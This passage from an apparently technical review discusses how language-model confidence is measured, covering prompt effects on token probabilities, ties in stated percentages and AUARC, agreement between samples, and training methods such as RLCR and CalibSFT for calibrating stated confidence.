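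Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement in hedges and percentages to better instruction following. Their prompts require an answer on one line and a label on the next, and a base model may continue the text differently. If this explanation is right, tuning may have taught the models to produce a usable label without making them better at detecting their own errors. The explanation also suggests that examples should help base models more than tuned ones, because the examples show the format that a base model would otherwise miss.

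## The same answer gets different scores under different measurements

Terranova and colleagues found larger errors in token probabilities when the prompt also asked for a hedge. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much such changes in measurement can affect a comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only how they calculated the scores.

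Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short questions, giving 20 combinations. One prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept the answer and stated confidence from that reply fixed, then placed the answer after different texts and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens.

### Five choices behind one comparison

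The table shows how much each choice they varied changed the gap between the two kinds of confidence, averaged over the combinations. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for token probabilities measured after the bare question and the second for those measured after the original prompt.

| Choice | Alternatives | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | Bare question, or the prompt that produced the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
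| String scored | The model's answer, or the dataset's reference answer | 0.054 / 0.224 | 0.061 / 0.093 |
| Combining tokens | Geometric mean of all tokens, or the first token only | 0.054 / 0.060 | 0.070 / 0.026 |
| Grading | One string contains the other, or exact match | 0.181 / 0.005 | 0.033 / 0.027 |
| Calculating ECE | Ten bins, or one of three methods without bins | Up to 0.027 / 0.010 | – |

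When the prompt contained only the question, the gap averaged 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. Changing the text before the answer therefore changed the gap by about as much as its average size. On each measure, it also changed which kind of confidence scored better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes supported by the confidence intervals.

Scoring the reference answer is a mistake, because the probability is then for the reference answer while the grade is for the answer the model gave. This can also make the method look better than it is. With the original prompt, it raised the AUROC of token confidence from 0.757 to 0.783, presumably because a model that assigns a high probability to the reference answer has usually given that answer. It also can't be done when a user asks a new question, because there is no reference answer to score.

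The average scores show why ECE alone would have hidden most of the effect.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | – |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.149 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The ECE of token confidence looks the same in both rows, but the errors are in opposite directions. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. Which text gave better calibration depended mainly on how hard the questions were. The original prompt did better in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those below 50%.

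AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, so the preceding text changed the ranking of the answers as well as the size of their scores. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, of up to 72 billion parameters.

### How one sentence changes a token's probability

Suppose the prompt contains only the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Many models would answer in a full sentence. In an invented example, the first token is "The" with a probability of 0.80, "Canberra" with 0.15 and "Sydney" with 0.03. If we add one of Kim and Kang's instructions, "Give ONLY the guess, no other words or explanation," the probability of "The" falls to 0.02, while "Canberra" rises to 0.80 and "Sydney" to 0.16.

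The model still assigns Canberra five times the probability of Sydney, but the token confidence in Canberra has risen from 0.15 to 0.80. After the bare question, the score mostly measured whether the model would answer in one word.

The same effect can change how answers rank. Suppose the model is also asked how many bones an adult human has, answers "205" instead of 206, and tends to open such answers with the number. The probability of "205" might be 0.30 after the bare question and 0.40 after the instruction. This wrong answer would then rank above Canberra after the bare question but below it after the instruction.

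Kim and Kang's results fit this explanation, though they don't attribute the shift to any single part of the prompt. They built up the original prompt in stages, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply. With the question alone, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.549. The instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.722, and the rest of the layout raised it to 0.742. Adding the request for a probability lowered it to 0.709, and replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised it to 0.757. When they used "Guess:" throughout, the request for a probability barely changed the AUROC (0.759 without it, 0.757 with it). Two prompts that don't mention confidence can therefore produce very different AUROCs for token confidence.

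Smaller changes in wording can matter too. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, used ten versions of an instruction to ask a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to name the electrode where oxidation occurs. The model always gave the right answer, the anode, but the probability of the answer ranged from 0.72 to 1.00. P(True) was 1.00 with five of the wordings and 0.00 with the other five, while stated confidence was 95% every time.

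### Few-shot examples as preceding text

The examples in a few-shot prompt come before the answer, so they can have the same effect. Three questions with one-word answers show the model that a one-word answer is expected, much as the instruction does. Kim and Kang did not test worked examples, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could also differ in base models, where the shift they measured in ECE was about half as large and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. Those results are less reliable, because base models often did not follow the requested format and the researchers had to discard many replies.

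A fair comparison between a model's stated label and its token probability has to use the same few-shot examples for both. If the token probability comes from a bare question instead, it is at a disadvantage unrelated to what the model knows. Kim and Kang recommend measuring token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer. They checked this with a second set of answers, which the models wrote under the short-guess instruction. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.775 in that prompt, 0.730 in the prompt that asked for a probability and 0.573 after the bare question.

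Changing the examples may also undo a correction. When Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic regression to token confidence in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was 0.124 to 0.149 worse than when they fitted it in the context where it was applied. Anyone who replaces the examples in a prompt should therefore recheck any cut-off. Lin, Hilton and Evans drew new examples for every question, which reduced copying in the labels. With token probabilities, doing this would mean measuring each answer in a slightly different context.

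The confidence scores in the examples also affect the scores a model states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models. When the examples all had the same confidence score, the models' own scores bunched together and followed the token probabilities less closely. Very high scores in the examples raised the models' scores and made them less varied. Examples with slightly different scores worked better.

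Zhang and colleagues also removed the confidence request from their classification prompts. Accuracy did not change, and in instruction-tuned models no measure of the token probabilities changed significantly. This makes the five hedged examples a more likely cause of Terranova and colleagues' result than the request. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 10 rather than a hedge.

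In the tests, criticism, praise and even irrelevant text at the start of the prompt raised the models' stated confidence but weakened its link to token probabilities. Telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect their internal probabilities didn't significantly strengthen the link.

### When many answers have the same label

Stated percentages are also hard to evaluate because models use so few of them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-Based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, gives an extreme case. Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film reviews as positive or negative and used only eight different confidence values. It gave a confidence of exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. A scale from 0 to 9 didn't help, since the model then used seven values.

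A user who wants to discard doubtful answers has few cutoffs to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the reviews left an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no label in between. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes the same problem in detecting unsafe content and hallucinations, where the coarse values made it hard to achieve a chosen false alarm rate.

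Ties also affect the scoring. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). If $A(r)$ is the accuracy of the answers that remain after a user rejects the least confident share $r$, then

$$AUARC = \int_0^1 A(r)\,dr$$

Higher is better, and by convention the accuracy is 1 when the user has rejected everything. The formula uses a value of $A$ for every $r$, but when a group of answers is tied on confidence, the user can't use confidence to reject only some of them. One solution is to draw straight lines between the points that the labels allow. Another is to draw steps, so that accuracy stays at its old level until the user can reject the whole group.

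Suppose a model gets six of ten answers right and labels all of them 95%. The user can only keep every answer, for an accuracy of 0.6, or reject every answer, which counts as an accuracy of 1. If accuracy is plotted against the share of answers kept, the area under a straight line between those two points is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.80, while the area under a step is 0.60. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy but gives each answer a different label, and that its answers, from least to most confident, are right, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right and right. Its area is 0.74 with straight lines and 0.72 with steps. The first model therefore scores higher than the second with straight lines but lower with steps, even though its constant label is useless for deciding which answers to keep.

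The researchers found the same reversal in real scores. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks.

| Estimate | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | Answers with the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
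| Token probability of the class | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |
| Stated digits weighted by probability | – | 0.736 | 1% |

Agreement fell from first place to last. With four samples, agreement can take only a handful of values, so this result is weak evidence about agreement between ten or twenty samples. The researchers recommend joining the curve's points with steps, because straight lines imply cut-offs that the method doesn't offer. They found that the public code of several earlier papers uses straight lines, partly because a standard Python library has no dedicated function for this curve.

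Their remedy for the ties uses the probabilities of the digits in the label. If $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit, the confidence in per cent is

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2=d)$$

Suppose a model writes "95%". For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.80, 8 a probability of 0.15 and 7 a probability of 0.05, so the weighted average of 90, 80 and 70 is 87.5. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.70, 0 a probability of 0.20 and 8 a probability of 0.10, which average 4.3. The confidence is the sum, 91.8%. Another answer labelled "95%" might have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 for the same three first digits. If its second-digit probabilities were the same, its confidence would be 88.3%, so the two answers would get different scores despite having the same label. The method is approximate because the probabilities for the second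 digit assume that the first was 9.

Weighting the digits raised AUARC from 0.713 for plain stated confidence to 0.736. The gain is mostly in finer cut-offs. On the film reviews, weighting produced 630 different values, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But ECE hardly changed (0.234 against 0.235), and asking for two guesses gave a better ECE and AUROC.

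The method resembles the weighted sum that Lin, Hilton and Evans used for GPT-3's labels. Averaging several stated labels did almost as well here (0.734) and needs no token probabilities, but it cost four times as much as asking once. Token probabilities were unavailable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where averaging raised AUARC from 0.771 to 0.790.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A useful confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes and change when the answer means something else. Xia and colleagues turned these requirements into three measures and applied them to 10 confidence estimation methods and 11 models.

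Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across the ten instruction wordings, averaged over questions. Stability is the same calculation across sampled answers that share a meaning. Sensitivity is the gap in confidence between answers with the most common meaning and answers with the rarest, minus the gap among answers with the most common meaning. If a method gives 0.9 to every "Canberra" and 0.3 to "Sydney", its sensitivity on that question is 0.6.

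The table averages the results over four sets of questions. P(IK) here is a probe that sees only the question.

| Estimate | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| P(IK) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Stated confidence looks the most dependable on the first two measures, but a model that writes 95% after nearly every answer would get the same result. The sensitivity of stated confidence is 0.06, which suggests that this explains much of the result. Robustness was 0.986 when the researchers reworded the instruction for answering, but it fell to 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence instead, a typical spread of about 9 percentage points for the same answer. The new wordings of the request included different scales, "certainty" in place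 of "probability", and a list of verbal expressions.

The robustness scores also leave out the most disruptive wordings, because Xia and colleagues compared only wordings that led to the same answer (64% to 88% of all wordings, depending on the question set). They also never reworded the question itself.

Low sensitivity is a serious fault in a label meant to help a user choose between two answers, but not in P(IK), which predicts success before the model has answered.

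Ordinary scores don't reveal this fault. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and used that rate as the label for every answer to the question, right or wrong. The labels had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of zero. GPT-3's arithmetic labels could have scored well for the same reason, since Lin, Hilton and Evans trained the model on success rates for whole groups of questions.

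Kim and Kang tested more directly how a model's stated confidence depends on the answer, by putting a supplied answer after "Guess:" and letting the model write only the probability. Models gave the reference answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and gave both the same confidence in 46% of pairs. On trivia questions, the spelling of a correct answer made a larger difference, with the reference form receiving 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. In the less usual form, the correct answer received slightly less confidence on average than the wrong one. Models also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, although the prompt did not identify the source of the answers.

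### Confidence that breaks the rules of probability

Matta and colleagues argue that a set of confidence scores should also make sense together. Their main tests used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and 16 sampled answers per question.

The first rule, which also underlies Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction, is that confidence in all the different answers to a question must add up to 1. The total missed 1 by an average of 5.06 for stated confidence and 4.13 for P(True). Errors this large mean the model gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. Agreement between samples adds up to 1 automatically, so it satisfies the rule regardless of how the model behaves.

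Another rule is that confidence in a two-step question should not exceed confidence in its second step when the answer to the first is supplied. For example, anyone who can give the population of Australia's capital must know the population of Canberra. Confidence measured by agreement broke this rule on 31.0% of questions, while stated confidence broke it on only 4.9%. Stated confidence was close to 100% for both questions, which left little room for a violation, so Matta and colleagues don't take the lower figure as a success.

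The 31% figure also calls for some caution. With 16 samples, an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of about 11 points, so two questions with equal underlying rates would often come out in the wrong order by chance. Matta and colleagues add that a violation may come from a difference between what a model generates and what it believes, rather than from inconsistent beliefs.

Unlike Xia and colleagues, they reworded the questions themselves. Agreement then changed by 0.163 on average and stated confidence by 0.025, a difference they again attributed to scores clustering near 100%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of a smaller Llama model reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212, but hardly changed its response to rewording (0.498 before and 0.488 after). So better calibration doesn't necessarily make a score less dependent on phrasing.

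### Which comparisons still hold

These results cast the most doubt on comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities on free-form answers. In Terranova and colleagues' free-form test, hedges had an ECE only 0.05 lower than token probabilities. That difference is much smaller than the 0.287 change in the gap that Kim and Kang produced by changing the preceding text. Older results can also be hard to reproduce. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 published studies and found that the studies fully stated the text and position used to measure the score for only 11 of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans, for instance, don't explain how they combined the tokens of a longer number in GPT-3's answer logit, though their explanation for the logit's poor score on questions with many correct answers doesn't depend on that detail.

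Multiple-choice comparisons are more stable. When Kim and Kang had the models answer with a letter, the AUROC gap changed by only 0.043 and the same method always scored better. This supports Terranova and colleagues' finding that option probabilities rank answers best. Terranova and colleagues' calibration figures are less secure, because they tested models from the same family as Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE gap in Kim and Kang's multiple-choice test still changed by 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other.

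This objection doesn't apply to experiments that add examples and keep the method the same, because they are designed to vary the preceding text. Anthropic's finding that 20 examples improved the calibration of P(True) therefore stands for the prompt it used. Very small differences are less reliable. The three examples in Yang, Wu and colleagues' study improved the Brier score on school maths by less than 0.003, and a different wording of the confidence request could easily change stated labels by more than that.

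Rankings based on AUARC with straight-line interpolation need recalculating because of ties. Ties do not inflate AUROC when each one counts as half.

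## Stated confidence compared with agreement between samples in recent models

Without token probabilities, a user has to rely on stated confidence or on agreement between samples. Measuring agreement takes a lot of compute, especially with reasoning models, because each sample may include tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly each estimate improves with more samples and whether combining them works better than using either alone.

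### Three estimates from the same samples

The researchers tested three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice, on subjects from mathematics to law. Each model answered every question ten times and stated its confidence each time. To estimate how well a user would do with $K$ samples, the researchers repeatedly drew $K$ of the ten responses at random and averaged the results.

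Let $\hat{a}$ be the most common of the $K$ answers, $n$ the number of samples that give it, and $c_i$ the confidence stated in sample $i$. The three estimates are the average stated confidence $V$, the agreement rate $A$, and a weighted sum of the two:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat{a}} c_i, \qquad A = \frac{n}{K}, \qquad S = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)V$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the main results. Suppose four of five samples answer "Canberra", with confidences of 90%, 95%, 85% and 90%, and one answers "Sydney" with 70%. Then $V$ is 0.90, $A$ is 0.80 and $S$ is 0.85. The 70% is not used in the calculation, so $S$ would be the same if the model had been 99% confident in Sydney.

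### How much a second sample adds

The table gives average AUROC over the three models. The science group includes health and economics, and the humanities group includes law and business.

| Estimate | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 5 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
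| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, two samples with the combined estimate did better than eight samples with either estimate alone. A second sample therefore helps most if the user both averages the stated confidence and checks whether the answers match. In science, a second statement of confidence raised AUROC by 0.020, and including agreement added another 0.044. Six more samples then added only 0.018.

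The combined estimate with two samples beat both single estimates with eight on 14 of the 17 tasks. It fell slightly short on a set of graduate-level science questions, on law, and on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Stated confidence did worst on law, with an AUROC of 0.574 from one sample and 0.594 from eight, compared with 0.668 for agreement between eight samples. With eight samples, agreement also beat stated confidence in physics, engineering and the AIME, although it was worse on average.

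Del and colleagues conclude that combining the estimates helps most in mathematics, and they connect this with the heavy use of mathematical problems in training reasoning models. Much of mathematics' lead over the other fields comes from the AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the mathematics average. AUROC there rose from 0.664 with one stated confidence to 0.895 with the combined estimate from two samples. On the other two mathematics tasks, which have over 1,300 questions each, the average gain was 0.079, not far above the 0.064 in both science and the humanities.

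The wording of the confidence request also affects the results. The main experiments used a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its certainty. In a separate comparison, a plain request gave a higher AUROC than this prompt in mathematics (0.732 against 0.694) but a lower one in the humanities (0.700 against 0.714). In another method, the model read its finished reasoning in a second pass and judged its confidence from the hedging words. This method was the worst of six in every subject group.

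### Why the two estimates complement each other

With two samples, agreement can only be 1 (the answers match) or 0.5 (they differ), so it divides the questions into just two groups. Stated confidence can rank the questions within each group. The four questions below are an invented example.

| Two answers | Chosen answer | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 42 | Right | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.985 |
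| 17 and 17 | Right | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.950 |
| 8 and 8 | Wrong | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.910 |
| 5 and 6 | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.725 |

Two right and two wrong answers make four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Stated confidence ranks three of these pairs correctly but puts the wrong "5" above the right "17". Agreement ranks two pairs correctly and ties on the other two. Each estimate alone has an AUROC of 0.75. The combined estimate ranks all four pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 1.

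This also helps explain why the weight $\lambda$ hardly mattered when Del and colleagues varied it. If all stated confidences lie between 0.80 and 1.00, then with equal weights every matching pair scores at least 0.90 and every differing pair at most 0.75. The order of the questions is then the same for any $\lambda$ between about 0.29 and 1.

The advantage shrinks with more samples, because agreement between samples becomes a finer-grained measure and its ranking of questions grows more similar to that of stated confidence. The rank correlation between the two was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, where combining them helped most.

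The study measured only AUROC, so it doesn't establish that the combined score works as a probability. For example, if two answers differ and the one chosen at random has a stated confidence of 95%, its combined score is 0.725, although at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

### Five samples from GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compares 24 methods on calibration as well as ranking, using GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and each method was scored on 500 questions per dataset. Four of the methods rely on stated confidence, and these were each tested with one response and with five. The table gives averages over three sets of free-form questions.

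| What the model writes | AUROC, one response | AUROC, five | ECE, one response | ECE, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Two candidate answers with confidences | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", adding up to 1 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
| One answer with a hedging phrase | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |

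Repetition improved every method on both measures and narrowed the differences between the methods. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so the gain was almost entirely in the confidence scores.

The third method also did well with a single response, with an AUROC of 0.771. Semantic entropy computed from five samples scored 0.761, and the best method that used only the similarity between samples scored 0.783. Having the model consider rival answers within one response can thus replace some of the sampling. By contrast, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that asking Qwen3-8B for several guesses at once worked worse than P(True). The comparison here is with a single stated number, which is a weaker baseline, and the "none of the above" option lets the model express doubt about all its candidates.

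On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time. Its single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.643, which corresponds to an average confidence of about 91% if it was too high throughout. With five responses, accuracy rose only to 28%, but ECE fell to 0.319. Average confidence was therefore at most 60%, because it can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

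Averaging five numbers near 91% would not give 60%. The drop makes sense if the program adds up the confidences for one answer and divides by all five samples, including those that gave a different answer:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat{a}} c_i = \frac{n}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat{a}} c_i = A \times V$$

On this reading, "repeated stated confidence" is the agreement rate multiplied by the average stated confidence, whereas Del and colleagues add the two quantities. Much of its advantage over a single response probably comes from agreement.

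### Stray samples on easy questions

Multiplying by the agreement rate can only lower a confidence score. This helps an overconfident model but harms one whose confidence was already about right. For example, on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation about a passage, GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the questions correctly, and its single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.010. With five responses, the ECE rose to 0.108 and the Brier score rose from 0.041 to 0.086.

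A simplified case shows how few stray samples this takes. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right and always states 95%, so its ECE is zero. It now answers each question five times. On 50 questions all five answers match, and the score stays at 0.95. On the other 50, one answer differs, and the score is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.95 + 0}{5} = 0.76$$

If the chosen answer is still right 95% of the time in both groups, half the questions have a gap of 0.19 and the ECE is 0.095. That is close to GPT-5-mini's ECE, even though only 50 of the 500 samples were strays. The Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.066.

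A sample that is grouped apart from the others isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more than the other models do, and a program that compares meanings may put two phrasings of the same answer into different groups.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same problem on CoQA, with an ECE of 0.065 from one response and 0.106 from five. But the ranking of its answers improved, from an AUROC of 0.668 to 0.817, and GPT-5-mini's improved from 0.682 to 0.727. The repeated version is therefore still better for deciding which answers to check first. The percentages need a correction fitted on questions of similar difficulty, because one fitted on an easy set would raise scores that are already too high on a hard set.

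Instructions to be cautious can make the effect much larger. SteerConf, one of the methods in the evaluation, puts each question to the model several times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. It then multiplies the average confidence by measures of how stable the answers and confidences are. It had the best average AUROC on free-form questions (0.826), but on CoQA its ECE with GPT-5-mini was 0.44, even though 96% of the answers were correct. The researchers attribute this to the model overreacting to the most cautious instruction.

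### Reasoning models use only the top of the scale

Stated confidence also has a weakness, since it can be high even when the answer is wrong. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most of the rest used a few high values. The confidence stated for wrong answers was also concentrated at the top of the scale.

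Bunching limits calibration because a label cannot match a success rate that the model never states. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right and $C$ the confidence the model writes, which may vary between runs. If the label gives no further information about whether the answer is right, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which does not depend on the label, plus the average of $(C-p)^2$, as it was for capability calibration. Suppose $p$ is 0.40 and the model writes 95% in 98 of 100 runs and 40% in the other two. The first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.98 × 0.55², or about 0.30, so more than half of the expected score of 0.54 comes from the difference between the labels and $p$.

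The natural remedy is to train the model to state better values. A reinforcement learning method called RLCR uses the reward

$$R = Y - (C-Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if the model states 90%, but only −0.04 if it states 20%. The reward therefore favours honest labels, but training can only reinforce labels that the model actually writes.

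Wang and colleagues make this precise. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes label $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that label, and $J$ the average reward over all labels. The gradient that changes the label's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A rare label gets a small update even if it is the best one available. In the example above, the gradient for the correct 40% label is 0.006. If the model wrote 40% and 95% equally often, the gradient would be 0.076, about thirteen times as large. The model also has to write the label before training can reward it. If each response had a 2% chance of including the label, it would appear in a set of eight responses only 15% of the time.

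During training with RLCR and two similar methods, calibration error on the training responses fell, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The few confidence values the models used most had moved closer to average accuracy, but the models had not become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B solved 91% of the problems in one mathematics test and 52% in another, but its average confidence on the two tests differed by only about 10 points. The three most common values still made up 68% of its labels on mathematics.

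### Teaching a model to use the whole scale

To spread the labels out, Wang and colleagues added a round of fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each training problem and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 that were right, and 1 if that response was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.60, so right answers are labeled 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average label is still 60%.

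The mixed labels address a weakness in the labels that Lin, Hilton and Evans gave GPT-3, which were the same for right and wrong answers within a group of problems. In a smaller comparison by Wang and colleagues, AUROC on mathematics was 0.797 with the mixed labels, 0.733 with only the success rate, and 0.681 with only 1 and 0.

Most of the raw labels were exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers selected an equal number of responses for each value on the scale. The model learned confidence from all of these responses but learned reasoning only from those with correct answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

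| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR alone considerably improved the AUROC on these tests, though it fell on the training responses. Bunched labels therefore limit training but don't prevent it. Adding CalibSFT improved all four scores, but the error on general questions was still large, at 18 points.

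Fine-tuning alone worsened calibration on easy problems, much as it did on CoQA. A wide spread of labels is useful only if the model gives the low ones to questions it is likely to get wrong. The released model solved 94% of GSM8K's school maths problems, and its high labels were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.034. After CalibSFT, accuracy was about the same but the ECE was 0.306. Reinforcement learning then reduced it to 0.028.

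A finer confidence scale also reduced calibration error once the model used its full range. After CalibSFT followed by RLCR, the error on mathematics was 0.159 with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", 0.141 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.086 with probabilities in steps of 0.01.

### Instructions and examples in these studies

Wang and colleagues asked for confidence using prompts that explained the scale and the format but contained no worked examples. Del and colleagues also used instructions to obtain confidence, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* took its prompts for stated confidence from an earlier paper on reasoning over candidate answers. The results above therefore mostly describe how models use the scale without worked examples.

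Examples might counteract the bunching without any training. Yang, Tsai and Yamada spread the percentages in their five examples over the scale for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues found that identical scores in the examples made a model's own scores bunch together. Yang, Wu and colleagues' 2026 comparison included a direct test of examples on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, whose Brier scores hardly changed with three examples. But the model gave its confidence before answering, so the result doesn't show whether examples would spread out the labels that a reasoning model writes after its answer.

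### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Agreement detects errors only if they vary between samples, and long reasoning may reduce that variation. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort with the same total number of tokens. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement was much worse at identifying correct answers at high effort than at low effort, while stated confidence remained useful. The researchers had expected that a model might consider and discard several solutions within one long response, so its responses would differ less.

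Qwen3-30B-A3B's results on GSM8K are the clearest sign of repeated errors. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.570 with two samples and 0.597 with eight, so quadrupling the cost gained almost nothing. Suppose all eight samples agreed whenever the answer was right, and a share $w$ of the wrong answers were also unanimous. Unanimous wrong answers tie with the right ones, and the rest rank below them, so

$$AUROC = (1-w) + \frac{w}{2} = 1 - \frac{w}{2}$$

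An AUROC of 0.597 then means that $w$ is about 0.81, so under this assumption the model gave the same wrong answer all eight times on about four fifths of the problems it got wrong. The answer key may be wrong for some of these problems, which further sampling would not reveal either.

Stated confidence did better on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.671 from one sample and 0.777 from eight. Combining it with agreement gave 0.780. The model's percentages must therefore have been somewhat lower on many of the unanimous errors, even if still high. This is a good reason to record the stated confidence in every sample instead of only counting answers.

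Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, build the possibility of a shared mistake into the calculation. They ask a mathematics question five times, with instructions ranging from cautious to confident, and adjust each stated confidence for the instruction that produced it. The program then divides the probability among the answers and an extra option, that none of them is right. With the method's weights set to simple values, an answer $a$ and the extra option receive the following evidence, where $m$ is the number of different answers and $q_i$ the adjusted confidence:

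$$\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{m+1} + \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} q_i, \qquad \alpha(\text{none}) = \frac{1}{m+1} + \sum_i (1-q_i)$$

The probability of each option is its share of the total. If all five answers are "12", each with an adjusted confidence of 0.60, then "12" receives 3.5 and "none" receives 2.5, so the confidence in "12" is 3.5/6 = 0.58. Agreement alone would have given a confidence of 1. If the adjusted confidence is 0.95 each time, the confidence in "12" is 0.88. The full method learns its weights from problems with known answers and makes a final correction to the percentages.

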